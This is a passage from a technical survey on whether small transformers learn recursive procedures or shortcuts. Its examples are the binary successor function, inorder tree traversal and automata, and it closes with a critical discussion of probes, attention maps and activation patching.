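There is also an exact shortcut that works at any depth. Inorder traversal writes a value at the moment its left branch ends. In the string, a left branch ends with `)` or `LEAF`, and the right branch begins immediately afterwards with `(` or `LEAF`. So one can find the end of every left branch by looking at pairs of neighbouring tokens:

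```
for each ")" or LEAF whose next token is "(" or LEAF:
    if it is LEAF:   write the value just before it
    if it is ")":    write the value just before the matching "("
```

For the six-node tree, this gives:

| End of a left branch | Value written |
|---|---|
| `LEAF` after `c` | `c` |
| `)` closing the subtree at `c` | `b` |
| `LEAF` after `d` | `d` |
| `)` closing the subtree at `b` | `a` |
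| `LEAF` after `f` | `f` |
| `)` closing the subtree at `f` | `e` |

We can match the brackets by counting how many are open at each point. The partner of a closing bracket is the most recent opening bracket at the same level. There is only one kind of bracket, so a count is enough and no stack is needed. We can also do this for all positions at once. Zhang and colleagues come close to this counting method in their later discussion, saying that trees of arbitrary depth require a counter.

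The counting shortcut is still much harder than deleting brackets. It requires finding the ends of left branches, matching brackets over long distances and putting the results in order. A small transformer would plausibly not find it in training, but that would not mean that no shortcut exists.

Experiments that test only bracket matching suggest that transformers can learn part of what tree traversal requires. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trained transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. When nesting was limited to depth 4, the models solved the task at every size tested, with either one or two kinds of bracket, but they did not generalize far to longer strings. When nesting was unlimited, they solved it only up to length 64, even with one kind of bracket, for which a simple counting program works at every length. Training may therefore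 not find a counting solution even when one exists.

Zhang and colleagues also tried larger models on the tree tasks. Accuracy increased with the number of layers and the width of the vectors. In four-layer models, adding heads while keeping the width the same also helped the models handle more complex cases. They attribute this to different heads specialising in brackets at different depths. The trend is consistent with this explanation, but extra heads could help in other ways, for example by letting the model look up more tokens at once.

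These changes help without giving the transformer a stack, so part of the failure comes from the size of the models. The small training set may also contribute. A tree with *n* nodes takes 4*n* − 1 tokens in this notation, and six levels hold at most 63 nodes, so the training inputs total at most about five million tokens. Zhang and colleagues do not report a run with more trees.

### A larger model learns a harder tree structure

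Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied tree structure in strings with far more data and a much larger model. Their strings come from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols. The rules might replace a root symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, then replace each of those in the same way, down to the symbols that appear in the string. The main grammars have seven levels, counting the root and the final string, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols.

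The strings contain no brackets, and short stretches are often ambiguous, so recovering the tree usually requires comparing many possible ways to divide the string. In the traversal task, the strings mark the divisions explicitly.

The main model used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers, 12 heads and 86 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it from random parameters on 4.9 billion tokens of fresh strings. They report similar conclusions from training on a fixed set of 100 million tokens. The model learned to complete strings according to the grammar, but made more errors on the harder grammars. Smaller versions could not learn the hardest grammar.

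The models never saw the trees behind the strings, so Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to test whether the last layer contained them. For each position, the probe had to name the symbol at each level of the tree from which that part of the string came. On the hardest grammar, the accuracies were:

| Model | Level just above the string | Level just below the root |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design with relative positions | 100% | 93.5% |
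| GPT-2 design with absolute positions | 100% | 85.9% |
| DeBERTa, an encoder-only model | 100% | 77.5% |
| Untrained model | 71.3% | 68.6% |

DeBERTa's 77.5% is only a modest improvement on what a probe can get from the untrained model, whose parameters are random. Allen-Zhu and Li think DeBERTa learns less about the upper levels because its training task is to fill in missing tokens, which it can often do from the nearby symbols alone.

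Where the models store this information suggests how they use it. The vectors at the end of a subtree and at the positions immediately beside it are enough to identify the symbols above it. Attention from the end of one subtree also tends to go to the end of the adjacent one. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, which solves small problems, stores the answers and combines them to solve larger ones. For a grammar, it first finds which symbols could have produced short stretches of the string, then joins neighbouring stretches to find which could have produced longer ones.

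Dynamic programming is a natural way for a transformer to process a tree without a stack. It can start at the bottom of the tree and store each result at a position in the sequence, which avoids the pending calls that recursion from the root creates. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows, by constructing the transformers by hand, that deep transformers can carry out this procedure exactly for grammars of a fixed depth.

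The evidence that trained models do the same is weaker, because it comes from probes and attention patterns, without interventions on either. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that attention based only on position works surprisingly well. On the hardest grammars, a variant whose heads average over fixed windows matched the grammars' probabilities better than the original GPT-2 design. Attention that depended on both relative position and the tokens did better still.

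In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, absolute position codes gave the worst results on the hardest grammars. Zhang and colleagues used absolute codes to keep the analysis simple, which may help explain their models' failure at inorder traversal. Their models also differed from Allen-Zhu and Li's best ones in size, training data and task, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Allen-Zhu and Li's results do show that a transformer without a stack can learn a great deal about a tree of depth 7.

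Transformers trained on strings that encode trees do not always learn to use the tree structure. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a transformer had to evaluate a tree from the bottom up. It got 75% to 80% of answers right on shallow trees and about 68% at depth 6, while the correct procedure gets 100%. At every depth, its accuracy was almost the same as that of a simple network that received only the sum of the leaves. The transformer had apparently learned to rely on that sum, which ignores how the tree is arranged. Such a shortcut can often give the right answer on a task with few possible answers, but it would almost always fail on inorder traversal, where a single misplaced value makes the whole answer wrong.

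### Climbing one level per layer

The climb from `d` to `a` in the six-node tree resembles a task that researchers have explained in much more detail. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal leaf and the root. The output is the path from the root to the goal.

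The model is a decoder-only transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path correctly in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

It works backwards from the goal. Suppose that the goal is `d` in the six-node tree and that the model is about to write the node after `a`:

- In the first layer, the second node of each edge picks up the first. The position for `d` now also records that its parent is `b`. The goal, `d`, moves to the position where the model will write its answer.
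- In the second layer, the head looks up `d` and retrieves its parent, `b`.
- In the third layer, the head looks up `b` and retrieves `a`, which is where the path currently ends. The next node must therefore be `b`.

Each layer after the first can climb one level, so six layers can climb five. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree. If the head supplies only the node two levels above the goal, this replacement should change nothing as long as both trees have the same node there. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well with these replacements.

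For longer paths, the model also starts climbing from other nodes, at positions whose tokens it no longer needs. It can then join these partial paths to the one that starts at the goal. The researchers replaced the stored partial paths with ones from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

The model also has a fallback that does not find the path. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves. This is often a good guess on a long path, because a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches. The model therefore reaches 99.7% accuracy by combining an exact method for short paths with a parallel extension and a guess for longer ones. The detailed analysis covers only one trained model and only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although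 training used shuffled lists.

Brinkmann and colleagues connect their result to the work on structural recursion, arguing that ordinary next-token training pushes a model towards shortcuts by forcing it to unroll a whole recursion in a single pass. Such a shortcut can be a sensible algorithm with a depth limit, as it is in their own model. If an inorder model climbed the tree in the same way, a two-layer decoder would have too few layers to climb five levels. Extra layers would then help, as Zhang and colleagues found. Counting brackets would avoid the climb, but the model would have to learn to do it.

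Theoretical papers differ on how quickly the limit grows with the number of layers. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) assumes that the greatest depth a model can handle in one pass is proportional to the number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers in which each additional layer doubles how far ahead the model can check before it moves. The one level per layer that Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned is therefore not a general limit on transformers.

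### Writing down the walk

Both the path-finding model and the inorder models must work out several moves before writing a token. The task becomes easier if the model writes out every move. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a one-layer transformer learns the same kind of path-finding task by writing the path from the goal to the root, one node at a time. If it has to give the path from the root to the goal, it writes the backward path first and then reverses it.

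The equivalent for a traversal is to record the whole walk through the tree, including each return to a parent. This is a depth-first search. For the six-node tree, the walk is

```
a b c b d b a e f e a
```

A walk through a tree with *n* nodes has 2*n* − 1 entries, here 11. Each move goes to a neighbouring node, so the model never has to climb several levels at once.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* analyses such walks on directed graphs, of which trees are a simple case. It measures a transformer's size as the number of heads times their width times the numerical precision. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size of at least order *N*², while order *N* log *N* is enough with two layers. The first layer makes each node's predecessor available, and the second has competing heads for moving forward and going back. The paper also proves that training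 on written walks can produce this mechanism when the examples follow a specially designed sequence.

A written walk can even support functions that combine results from both subtrees. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) constructs a transformer with four layers and two heads that computes a tree's Strahler number, a measure of how much it branches, during a walk of 2*n* − 1 steps. A leaf has the number 1. A node with two children takes the larger of their numbers, or one more if they are equal. In the example, `c` and `d` both have 1, so `b` has 2. The construction stores partial results in vectors of width 6*n* + 14, so a larger tree needs a wider network. The paper shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

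Zhang and colleagues' inorder models had two decoder layers, but their training outputs didn't show every step of the walk through the tree. The outputs contained `d` followed directly by `a`, without the return through `b`.

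## Why training finds shortcuts instead of recursion

Researchers have reconstructed procedures from networks trained on the successor function, addition and partial tree traversals, and none of these procedures contains a recursive call. Some are exact, and others fail on inputs that a better shortcut would handle. One possible explanation is that a transformer cannot carry out the recursion at all, in which case a deeper network might help. Another is that training favours some procedures over others that the same network could carry out, and presenting the task differently might change which one it learns. The examples may also do too little to correct a procedure that is nearly right, which different data might fix.

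### Many steps in a few layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed set of states they are in. If *q*ₜ is the state after *t* symbols and σₜ is the symbol at step *t*, then

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where δ is the automaton's table of moves. Following this rule directly takes *T* steps for *T* symbols. A transformer could use one layer for each step, but it usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols.

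When the digits are in reverse order, an automaton with two states, "carry" and "no carry", can compute the successor function. It starts in the carry state. Each digit acts as a map from the old state to the new one. `X1` is the map K (keep), which leaves the state unchanged, and `X0` is the map C (clear), which changes it to "no carry".

We can combine two maps without knowing which state the automaton is in. Two Ks make a K, and any pair that includes a C makes a C. This lets all the positions work at once. In the first round, each position combines its own map with the one just before it. In the second round, it combines the result with the result two places back, and in the third, with the result four places back. Here is 254, or 11111110, with the least significant digit first:

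| Round | Digits each result can cover | Results at the eight positions |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | C K K K K K K K |
| 1 | 2 | C C K K K K K K |
| 2 | 4 | C C C C K K K K |
| 3 | 8 | C C C C C C C C |

After three rounds, each position has the combined effect of every digit up to and including its own. All the results are C, so no carry leaves any position. Only the first digit changes, so the result is 255. Reading the digits in turn would have taken eight steps. A thousand digits would take a thousand steps that way, but only ten rounds with this method.

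One transformer layer can perform one round, using attention to fetch the earlier map and the feed-forward network to combine the two maps. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every finite automaton, with depth proportional to log *T* and width that depends on the number of states. TriAdd, the rule Quirke and colleagues reconstructed for addition, combines maps in the same way, with a third map that sets the carry.

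The successor's carry is easier still to compute. The combined map is K only if every digit so far is 1, so a single attention step can determine the map by searching the lower digits for a 0. Liu and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, which they call solvable. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which splits an automaton into counters that cycle and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite. A single layer can handle each piece, and the number of pieces does not depend on the length of the input.

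### Where a fixed number of layers runs out

Some automata fall outside this class, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Assuming limited numerical precision and a width that grows only polynomially with *T*, Liu and colleagues proved that no constant number of layers is enough for these automata unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but no one has proved it.

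Nested Boolean expressions are on the hard side of this line. Take

(1 AND (0 OR 1)) OR (0 AND 1)

If every operator had a plain 0 or 1 on one side, evaluating the expression would be a chain of one-bit maps, much like a carry. The hard expressions have further expressions on both sides. Evaluating them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, whereas a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can evaluate Boolean expressions at every nesting depth in a single pass, though it could still manage a fixed depth. (Trained transformers do fail on deeper Boolean expressions, and a later section describes a remedy.)

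Bracket matching is on the easy side. If nesting has a maximum depth, a finite automaton can do it, and Liu and colleagues note that a transformer can too, with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the length of the string or the number of states. If nesting is unlimited but there is only one kind of bracket, counting is enough, and TC⁰ includes counting.

Inorder traversal needs only bracket matching and some lookups, so complexity theory gives no reason to expect transformers in general to fail at it. These theorems are too coarse to determine whether two encoder layers and two decoder layers are enough.

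For the successor in natural order, the network has too few layers to make a long chain of recursive calls. This limit does not explain its errors, because an exact shortcut exists.

### Learned shortcuts and their mistakes

Proving that a network exists does not show that training will find it, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Given a random sequence of 100 symbols, the transformer had to predict the automaton's state after each one. For every automaton, including two outside the solvable class, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. Automata in which the order of operations matters needed more layers, as the theory suggests. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

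Liu and colleagues trained many models to study such shortcuts, although they examined the internals of only a few and did not reconstruct complete algorithms. Zhang and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2024 that earlier work on these shortcuts was limited to constructed models.

The learned shortcuts were brittle. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer can count the 1s with attention, then use its feed-forward network to decide whether the count is odd. A random sequence of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so other counts are rare in training. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, and it was worse for those rare counts. This is consistent with counting but doesn't prove that the networks count.

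Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Shifting the position codes at random during training, much like the padding in the successor experiments, reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. An LSTM had perfect accuracy in all these tests. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and apply the same update to a memory vector at every step.

Liu and colleagues also got a transformer to work step by step by training it to write out each state before computing the next and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. Its accuracy then stayed perfect on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual proportions of 1s. The architecture can therefore carry out the sequential procedure if it writes down intermediate results, but it gets no practice at this when trained only on inputs and final outputs.

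### Short programs and long inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposes a way to predict which procedure a network will learn when it could carry out several that fit its training data. The proposal is based on RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program can change each token separately or gather information from other positions, as attention does, but it has no loops.

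RASP can describe networks that training is unlikely to find, so Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers. A program can only compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, so it cannot, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the input. Each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer.

They conjectured that a decoder-only transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

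- One transformer could do the task correctly at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is right on them but wrong on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a network tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training examples. They present this as a way to predict the network's behaviour, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

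Results on seven tasks fitted the conjecture. Counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols all have short programs, and networks generalized to longer inputs on all four. Zhou and colleagues found no short program for addition, parity or copying a string with repeated symbols, and networks failed on longer inputs for these tasks. Even on counting, networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

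An experiment by Zhou and colleagues is directly relevant to the successor's carry. They trained a transformer to compute the AND of 20 bits. Half of the training examples were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 in the first 15 places. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the network could have ignored them, but it was right on every test example with a 0 in those places. Searching every place for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, which is less than searching only some of them takes.

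This result counts against the guess that natural-order successor models trained on shallow examples learn to look for a 0 only near the end of the number. The transformer in the AND experiment could have learned a similar shortcut but did not. Natural order may instead be difficult because the model has to turn the result of the search into a position in the output.

Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments are a closer comparison. They put the same label before corresponding digits, so the network could find them without arithmetic on positions, then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry. Most runs were perfect when the network wrote the least significant digit first and training included sums of more than 40 digits. No run generalized when the network wrote the most significant digit first. As with the successor, the carry moves in the direction of writing only when the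 least significant digit comes first.

The successor models showed the same difference after training on shallow examples. Both orders lacked deep examples, so missing data alone cannot explain the difference.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a paper on which tasks transformers can learn efficiently, objects that a short RASP program does not make a task easy to learn. It accepts that a small network might find such a program by chance, but expects a large, randomly initialised network to mix many computations together until one starts to help. Another problem is that no one has a practical way to find the shortest program, so a short one may exist even if researchers fail to find it.

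### The conjecture as a theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each *n*, this learner takes the transformers that are correct on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and chooses one that is nearly as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights. For tasks in a certain class, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length *n*, provided *n* is large enough.

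The class consists of tasks that a single idealised transformer can do at every input length while using positions only in limited ways, such as attending to nearby tokens or following a repeating pattern. Huang and colleagues show that the class includes every task that can be programmed in a version of C-RASP, a language for counting tokens and comparing the counts. Matching one kind of bracket is in the class, but copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length are not.

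The proof about copying splits a sequence into two halves of length *N*. In the idealised transformer, everything the second half needs from the first fits into a number of bits proportional to log *N*. An arbitrary string of *N* binary digits needs *N* bits, so the transformer cannot copy every such string into the second half.

Experiments also supported the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages that have a suitable C-RASP program and failed on the four for which the researchers had proved that no such program exists.

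A negative result by Huang and colleagues shows why addition is harder than adding one. The carry in addition depends on the nearest column to the right that does not sum to nine, which can either set or clear it. Finding the carry is equivalent to finding which of two symbols came last while ignoring a third, and they proved that no program in their version of C-RASP can do this. In the binary successor function, nothing sets the carry again once a 0 has cleared it, so it is enough to count the zeros, which C-RASP can do.

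### What this implies for the two tasks

Neither group tested the successor or the tree traversals, so what follows is inference. For the successor, the main obstacle to length generalization is copying. Adding one to an even number changes its last digit and copies the rest. A network that could add one at every length could therefore also copy arbitrary binary strings at every length, which is impossible for the class that Huang and colleagues define. The argument holds for both digit orders.

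| Task | What a program has to do | What the conjecture suggests | What the small models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor, reverse order | check the output for an `X1`, and copy by position | easy carry, hard copying at new lengths | coped with deep inputs after shallow training |
| Successor, natural order | find the last `X0` before reaching it, and copy by position | harder carry, equally hard copying | did worse on deep inputs after shallow training |
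| Preorder traversal | find the next value, skipping brackets | easy if no value repeats | learned it |
| Inorder traversal | match brackets, then look up a value | a longer program, so slower to learn | failed |

These predictions may not fully apply to the successor and inorder models. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers decoder-only transformers with learned absolute position codes or none, while the successor models have an encoder and sinusoidal codes. The conjecture also assumes that a network has already mastered inputs like those in its training data. The inorder models had not, so their failure is not a failure of length generalization. For them, the relevant evidence is Zhou and colleagues' finding that networks also learn a task faster when a simpler program solves it.

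Networks that combine attention with a recurrent part provide more direct evidence for a bias in training. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) trained such networks on a task that requires both tracking a state and recalling earlier items. The attention part tended to learn shortcuts, and the whole network then did poorly on longer sequences. Delaying the training of the attention part prevented this. The architecture could therefore express a better solution, but training both parts from the start tended not to find it.

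### Errors that cost almost nothing

The natural-order successor algorithm is wrong on every all-ones number, and the training set includes a few of those numbers, so the algorithm is not the shortest program that fits all the examples. It does fit nearly all of them, and training by small steps may make little distinction between fitting nearly all the examples and fitting every one.

The size of the incentive can be estimated from the loss that training minimises, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct next token. Training normally supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, so the typical error on seven is one wrong prediction, an end token in place of the last `X0`. If the network gives that `X0` a probability of 1%, the loss there is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The largest training set has 17 such numbers among 131,072, so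 together they add about 0.0006 to the average loss per number.

The benefit of handling deeper recursion is also small. Extending a network's range from ten calls to eleven corrects its answer for only one number in 2,048. Long carries in addition are rarer still, because each extra step requires two digits that sum to nine, which random digits do only one time in ten.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, however. A recursive program handles the eleventh call the same way as the second, so a network that had learned such a program would not need training examples at depth eleven. Rare cases are a problem only if the network has to learn them separately.

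### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much networks reuse what they learn at one length when they learn another. One of their tasks was to add a sequence of numbers modulo *m*, which for *m* = 2 is parity. For each length *n*, they found the smallest training set, *N*ₙ, from which a network could learn that length alone. They also found the smallest set, *N*_joint, from which it could learn all lengths from 2 to *L* together. The sharing factor is

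κ = (*N*₂ + *N*₃ + … + *N*_*L*) / *N*_joint

If a network reuses one procedure across lengths, it should need much less data to learn the lengths together than separately, so κ should be well above 1. A value near 1 suggests separate solutions, and a value below 1 suggests that the lengths interfere with one another.

For addition modulo 5 on sequences of up to ten numbers, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format. The transformer needed the least data when it wrote out the running sums after reading the input, but κ in that format was only 0.28. This means that learning the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them all separately.

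Recurrent networks had sharing factors well above 1 when they output only the final answer, or when they output each running sum as they read the corresponding number. Their advantage disappeared when they had to output the sums after reading all the numbers, probably because they could not retain the whole input. The combinations of network and format with high sharing factors were also the ones that generalized to longer sequences.

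The figures for parity make the point more concretely. In one set of runs, Ebrahimi and colleagues used up all the training sequences of one length before adding any of the next, much as the successor models' training set runs from one upwards. These are the smallest training sets that worked, with each network in its better format:

| Longest sequence | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 9 |
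| 10 | 824 | 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7 |

There are 1,020 binary sequences of lengths 2 to 9, and the researchers kept up to a fifth of each length for validation. Sequences of length 10 therefore first appear when the training set reaches about 824 examples, and sequences of length 20 when it reaches about a million. The transformer apparently could not handle a length until it had seen examples of it, while the LSTM learned the rule from a handful of very short sequences.

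The sharing factor measures data, so it doesn't show what happens inside a network. A transformer might use one mechanism at all lengths and still need examples of each length to adjust it. But *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pattern. A transformer learned addition modulo 2 and modulo 6 only up to its training length, while recurrent networks whose updates depend on their current state kept working up to length 1,000.

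Recurrence is only a partial solution. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that it helped only when operations and positions were represented in suitable ways, and that accuracy still fell close to chance on much longer sequences. Larger fixed-depth transformers did not achieve comparable gains.

### When a shortcut comes too late

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, could vary how useful a shortcut was. They trained transformers on recurrences, sequences in which a fixed rule gives each term from earlier ones. One rule adds the last three terms, modulo 127:

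*q*ₜ = *q*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₂ + *q*ₜ₋₃

Subtracting the same rule for *q*ₜ₋₁ leaves *q*ₜ − *q*ₜ₋₁ = *q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄, and so

*q*ₜ = 2*q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄

This shortcut is exact and uses two terms instead of three. However, it needs the term four places back, so it cannot predict the fourth term, which the original rule can. Chen and colleagues call the number of initial predictions a shortcut misses its delay, which is 1 here.

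The delay determined what the networks learned:

| Delay | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | the shortcut, with little success on the original rule |
| 5 or 7 | the shortcut first, then the original rule |
| 9 or 13 | the original rule, with no shortcut phase |

A shortcut with a short delay makes only a few errors per sequence, so replacing it would reduce the loss only slightly. When Chen and colleagues gave the first prediction 40 times its normal weight in the loss, the networks learned the original rule without the shortcut phase, though they took longer to get the later terms right. Reweighting the loss was enough to change the solution, since the architecture and the sequences stayed the same.

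Giving extra weight to edge cases had failed for the successor function, perhaps because it affected only a few training steps. Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to the first prediction, which every sequence has, so it affected every step evenly.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks on several rules at once. In some experiments, a label before each term said which rule to apply. In others, each sequence followed one unlabelled rule, which the network had to infer. A two-layer network learned ten labelled rules but only two unlabelled ones. Introducing the unlabelled rules one at a time raised this to five, and a four-layer network reached ten. Training on all the rules together had failed beyond three or four, even in larger networks.

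These networks often did apply a rule step by step. Chen and colleagues tested unnamed rules that use the last two terms by replacing the start of a sequence with random numbers and keeping only a short stretch that followed one rule. The networks continued that stretch correctly at least 98% of the time. When the rule was named, the researchers randomised all the numbers, and all four networks trained without hidden terms still applied the rule to the last two numbers every time. Half of the runs trained with some terms hidden did not do so consistently.

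A transformer learns a recurrence much more easily than it learns a recursive function from inputs and outputs. Every intermediate value of a recurrence is in the sequence, so each new token needs only one application of the rule. The successor function comes close to this only when the digits are in reverse order, because the output so far then shows whether the carry has stopped.

### Matching failures to explanations

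The failures of the small models do not all have the same cause:

| Observation | Best-supported explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No sequence of calls in the natural-order successor | architecture | too few layers for long chains of calls |
| One-layer addition model loses long carries | architecture | more examples did not lower the final loss, but a second layer did |
| Natural-order successor fails on all-ones numbers | data | duplicating these cases helped the same network |
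| Shallow training hurts natural order more than reverse order | bias of training | deep examples were missing in both orders |
| Full inorder traversal fails | unresolved | larger networks did better, but no one has reported a run with more trees |

Training both orders on equal numbers of examples at every depth up to ten, then testing at greater depths, could help separate the causes of the successor results. Deep examples within the training range would no longer be rare, so if reverse order still generalized better, the remaining difference would have to come from the network and its training. Holding out the all-ones numbers at some lengths would also show whether the network had learned a general rule for them.

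For inorder traversal, one could try to hand-code the bracket-counting procedure into the weights of a network with the same two encoder and two decoder layers. If this worked, it would rule out the architecture as the obstacle at the tested depths. One could then train the same network from random weights on many more trees to test whether the problem was too little data. If the network still failed, the training process would be the likely cause. Continuing training from the hand-coded weights would show whether training keeps a correct solution that it did not find from random weights.

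## What mechanistic analysis can and cannot establish here

Zhang and colleagues examined their networks with attention maps, perturbations, probes and activation patching. Each method supports a different kind of conclusion, and none alone shows that a network follows a particular algorithm.

### Attention maps

Zhang and colleagues used attention maps only to form hypotheses, because the maps show no more than possible correlations.

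Attention maps may reveal little about how a transformer matches brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep. Earlier researchers had seen attention go to the last unmatched open bracket, as one might expect, because the usual procedure for this task keeps a stack of open brackets. Most of these networks did not show that pattern, although all of them reached at least 97% accuracy.

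Networks that differed only in their random starting point also had very different maps. Across 40 starting points, two maps for the same string differed by an average of 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for maps made of random numbers.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every token so far the same weight. Suppose that the first layer turns each bracket into a vector for its type and depth, and that the vectors of matching brackets are exact opposites. Every completed pair then cancels out of the average:

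```
tokens so far    (      [      ]      (
contribution    +r1    +s2    -s2    +r2
what remains    +r1                  +r2
```

Here `r` and `s` stand for round and square brackets, and the number is the depth. The deepest bracket left is a round one, so the next closing bracket must be round. The map for this network looks equally flat for every input, so we can't infer anything about the procedure from it.

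A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative, because networks that compute different functions can contain the same matrix. Wen and colleagues use these results to criticize methods that examine one component at a time, but acknowledge that readable attention patterns sometimes emerge.

The recursion head in the successor models is a useful clue but not a necessary part of a solution, since natural-order models trained at a low learning rate got nearly all their training examples right without a clear recursion head.

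### Perturbations

Perturbations give causal evidence, but only about what the researchers change, which in the successor models was always on the decoder's side.

In training, the partial output always agrees with the input, so planting an `X1` in the output also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Applying the results to ordinary runs requires assuming that the same mechanism operates in both cases. This assumption is reasonable when the model responds in an orderly way, for example by copying the rest of the input, but less so when the output breaks down after a few tokens.

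### Probes

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be present in a form the classifier cannot read, or the researchers may have destroyed it while preparing the data.

Averaging the encoder vectors can erase the token order that determines whether a recursive call is needed. In reverse order, five is `X1 X0 01` and six is `X0 X1 01`. Five starts with `X1`, so its successor needs a recursive call on the remaining digits, while six does not. If each encoder vector were only a token's vector plus a position code, the two averages would be identical, because both numbers use the same three tokens and the same three positions. No classifier could then tell them apart. Real encoder vectors also contain information from other positions,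 which may make the averages differ, but the probe would have to rely on that difference.

The yes-or-no probe on the successor models used such averages. It did not detect a difference between the digits that the carry rewrites and the other digits, which is visible in the plots of single-token vectors.

Probes on single tokens also did badly on the encoder, with one exception, but they had to predict the exact recursion depth at a token. The plots show whether the carry reaches that token, which is easier to predict, but neither paper reports a probe for it. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks lack a recursive condition.

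### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which parts of a network affect a particular output. Suppose that a model is partway through a traversal and about to write the root, `a`. The test takes three runs:

- In the clean run, the model receives the original input and favours `a`. The researchers save its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they replace `a` in the input with `g`, and the model favours `g`.
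- In the patched run, the model again receives the corrupted input, but the researchers replace one head's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

The score uses logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Let *D* be the logit of `a` minus the logit of `g`. The share of the difference that the patch recovers is

recovery = (*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted)

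If *D* is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, restoring that head recovers (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or half, of the difference.

Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain that restoring a clean activation tests whether a part is sufficient, while corrupting one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when heads work together:

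| How two heads combine | Restore one in a corrupted run | Corrupt one in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | the answer returns | nothing changes |
| Both are needed | nothing changes | the answer is lost |

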